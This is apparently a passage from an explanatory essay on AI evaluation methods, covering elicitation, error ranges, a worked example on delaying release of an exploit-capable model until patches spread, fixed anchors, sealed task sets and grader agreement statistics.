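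Their middle milestone, beating the median person on all ten faculties, is also harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fall short on at least one. Good tests don't exist yet for several faculties, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build some.

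The International Network's guidance is stronger on how to run a test. It recommends avoiding saturated benchmarks, reporting error ranges and recording every setting tried. For elicitation, it suggests dividing the questions into separate sets: a few for exploration, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Without the last set, testers could adjust their prompts to particular questions and overestimate the model.

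The guidance leaves out agent tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't explain how to get from a score to a decision. The US standards agency NIST covers some of this. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommends explicit statistical models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation adds to the uncertainty.

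When a model gives the same answers every time, testers have to specify whether its score describes only the questions asked or all questions of that kind. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right on every run, its score on those questions is certain, but 80% as an estimate for all such questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

### Should a release wait for patches?

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The developer can release it to everyone now, or give it to maintainers of important software first and to everyone else eight weeks later. Waiting makes sense if it prevents enough harm to justify withholding a useful product.

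The decision narrows what needs measuring from hacking skill in general to the ability to help skilled people turn flaws in widely used software into working exploits before users install the fixes. Finding flaws and repairing them should have separate scores, because a model that finds flaws much faster than it helps repair them would make eight weeks of early access less useful to defenders.

A suitable unit is skilled hours saved per working exploit. Testers should include the hours spent on failed attempts, which METR's task lengths leave out. Suppose 40 specialists each spend 40 hours using the best models already available, and 20 succeed. They spend 1,600 hours in total, or 80 hours per exploit. Another 40 specialists each spend 20 hours using the new model, and 32 succeed, which is 25 hours per exploit. The new model saves 55 hours per exploit.

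Hours saved have a true zero and equal steps, but saving the same number of hours does not always add the same amount of danger. If the skilled time needed per exploit fell further, from 25 hours to 5, that would save only 20 more hours, but the same people could produce five times as many exploits. Testers should therefore also report output, which in the example rises from 12.5 exploits per 1,000 skilled hours to 40, or 3.2 times as many.

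Testers could use a sealed set of old flaws in frozen copies of programs, with human times already recorded, as anchors. They could also keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it in every round, since a change in its results would mean that something in the test had changed. These anchors would fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. Some tasks should be too hard for every present system, to leave room for later models. The measure doesn't need invariance between people and models, because an exploit either works on the frozen copy or doesn't.

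Testers should try to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might in the months after release. They would switch off safeguards that attackers could probably get round, try several prompts and tools, and report the success rate at each level of spending.

The error range depends heavily on the number of attempts. To see how the range affects the decision, suppose attackers have 1,000 skilled hours a week, and giving defenders early access would reduce the share of vulnerable machines from 80% to 20% in eight weeks. The table shows the extra exploits per week that the new model would make possible, multiplied by the share of machines still vulnerable, with 95% intervals.

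| Specialists in each group | Increase in output | Release now | Release after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 to 6.4 times | 6 to 54 | 1.5 to 13.5 |
| 40 | 2.3 to 4.5 times | 13 to 35 | 3 to 9 |

Suppose the developer had set a danger threshold of 10 before the tests and promised to release only if the whole range was below it. With 40 specialists in each group, the developer should wait eight weeks. With ten in each group, the same success rates would not justify a release even after eight weeks, because the range still reaches 13.5. A bigger trial might therefore remove the need for a longer delay. The ranges reflect only chance variation in how many specialists succeed. They don't include errors in the assumed attackers' hours and patching speed, which could be larger.

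To check the measure against real attacks, testers should record before release how many flaws they expect attackers to exploit and how quickly, then compare these predictions with incident records. They could do the same for earlier models. If a past model saved many hours in trials but attacks did not increase, something other than skilled labour was probably limiting attackers. Counts of newly recorded flaws would be a poor check, because early access prompts people to search harder. One release is weak evidence for or against the measure, so testers would need to use the same unit across several releases.

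### When the requirements conflict

Fixed anchors conflict with the need for fresh tasks. A task that testers reuse for years can leak into training data, but new tasks may not be equally hard. Peh and colleagues describe how exam makers handle this by keeping the features that determine a question's difficulty and changing the ones that shouldn't matter, such as names and settings. But these changes can affect how well an AI does on the question, so testers should check each new version on the frozen model.

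Another method is to replace a few tasks each year and run some models on both the old and new sets to link the scores. Errors in these links build up, so if each yearly link has an independent error of about 5%, the error after nine years will be about 15%. For a release decision, where wrongly clearing a model could do great harm, a designer might prefer a small sealed set of tasks that testers seldom use. A public index that developers consult every week needs a steady supply of new tasks.

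Sealed tasks are hard for outsiders to check, so it matters who holds them. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and promised only verbally not to train on its problems. They add that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced o3. An independent holder would remove that conflict of interest. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with those that handle both images and text.

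Thorough elicitation can make comparisons less fair. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, but if testers tune the prompts for each model, any difference in scores will partly reflect the testers' effort. The International Network advises always scoring answers in the same way, but choosing how far to standardise the prompts based on the purpose of the test. Someone ranking models for sale might give each the same budget, while someone looking for danger should try to elicit the best performance from every model.

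A detailed profile also produces more false alarms. If testers watch 18 scores and each independently has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%. Designers can limit this by choosing in advance which few scores could stop a release and using the rest to explain the results.

Realistic tasks are often hard to score. A program can check whether an exploit works, but people or other models have to judge a security report, and they may disagree. Simple agreement rates can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of reports at random will agree 82% of the time, so graders who actually agree 90% of the time are only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no agreement figure corrected for chance, and proposes requiring at least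 0.80 on a similar statistic before a score can decide a release. If graders can't reach that level on realistic reports, a designer could use the narrower automatic test to decide the release and have people read a sample of the reports for problems the test misses.
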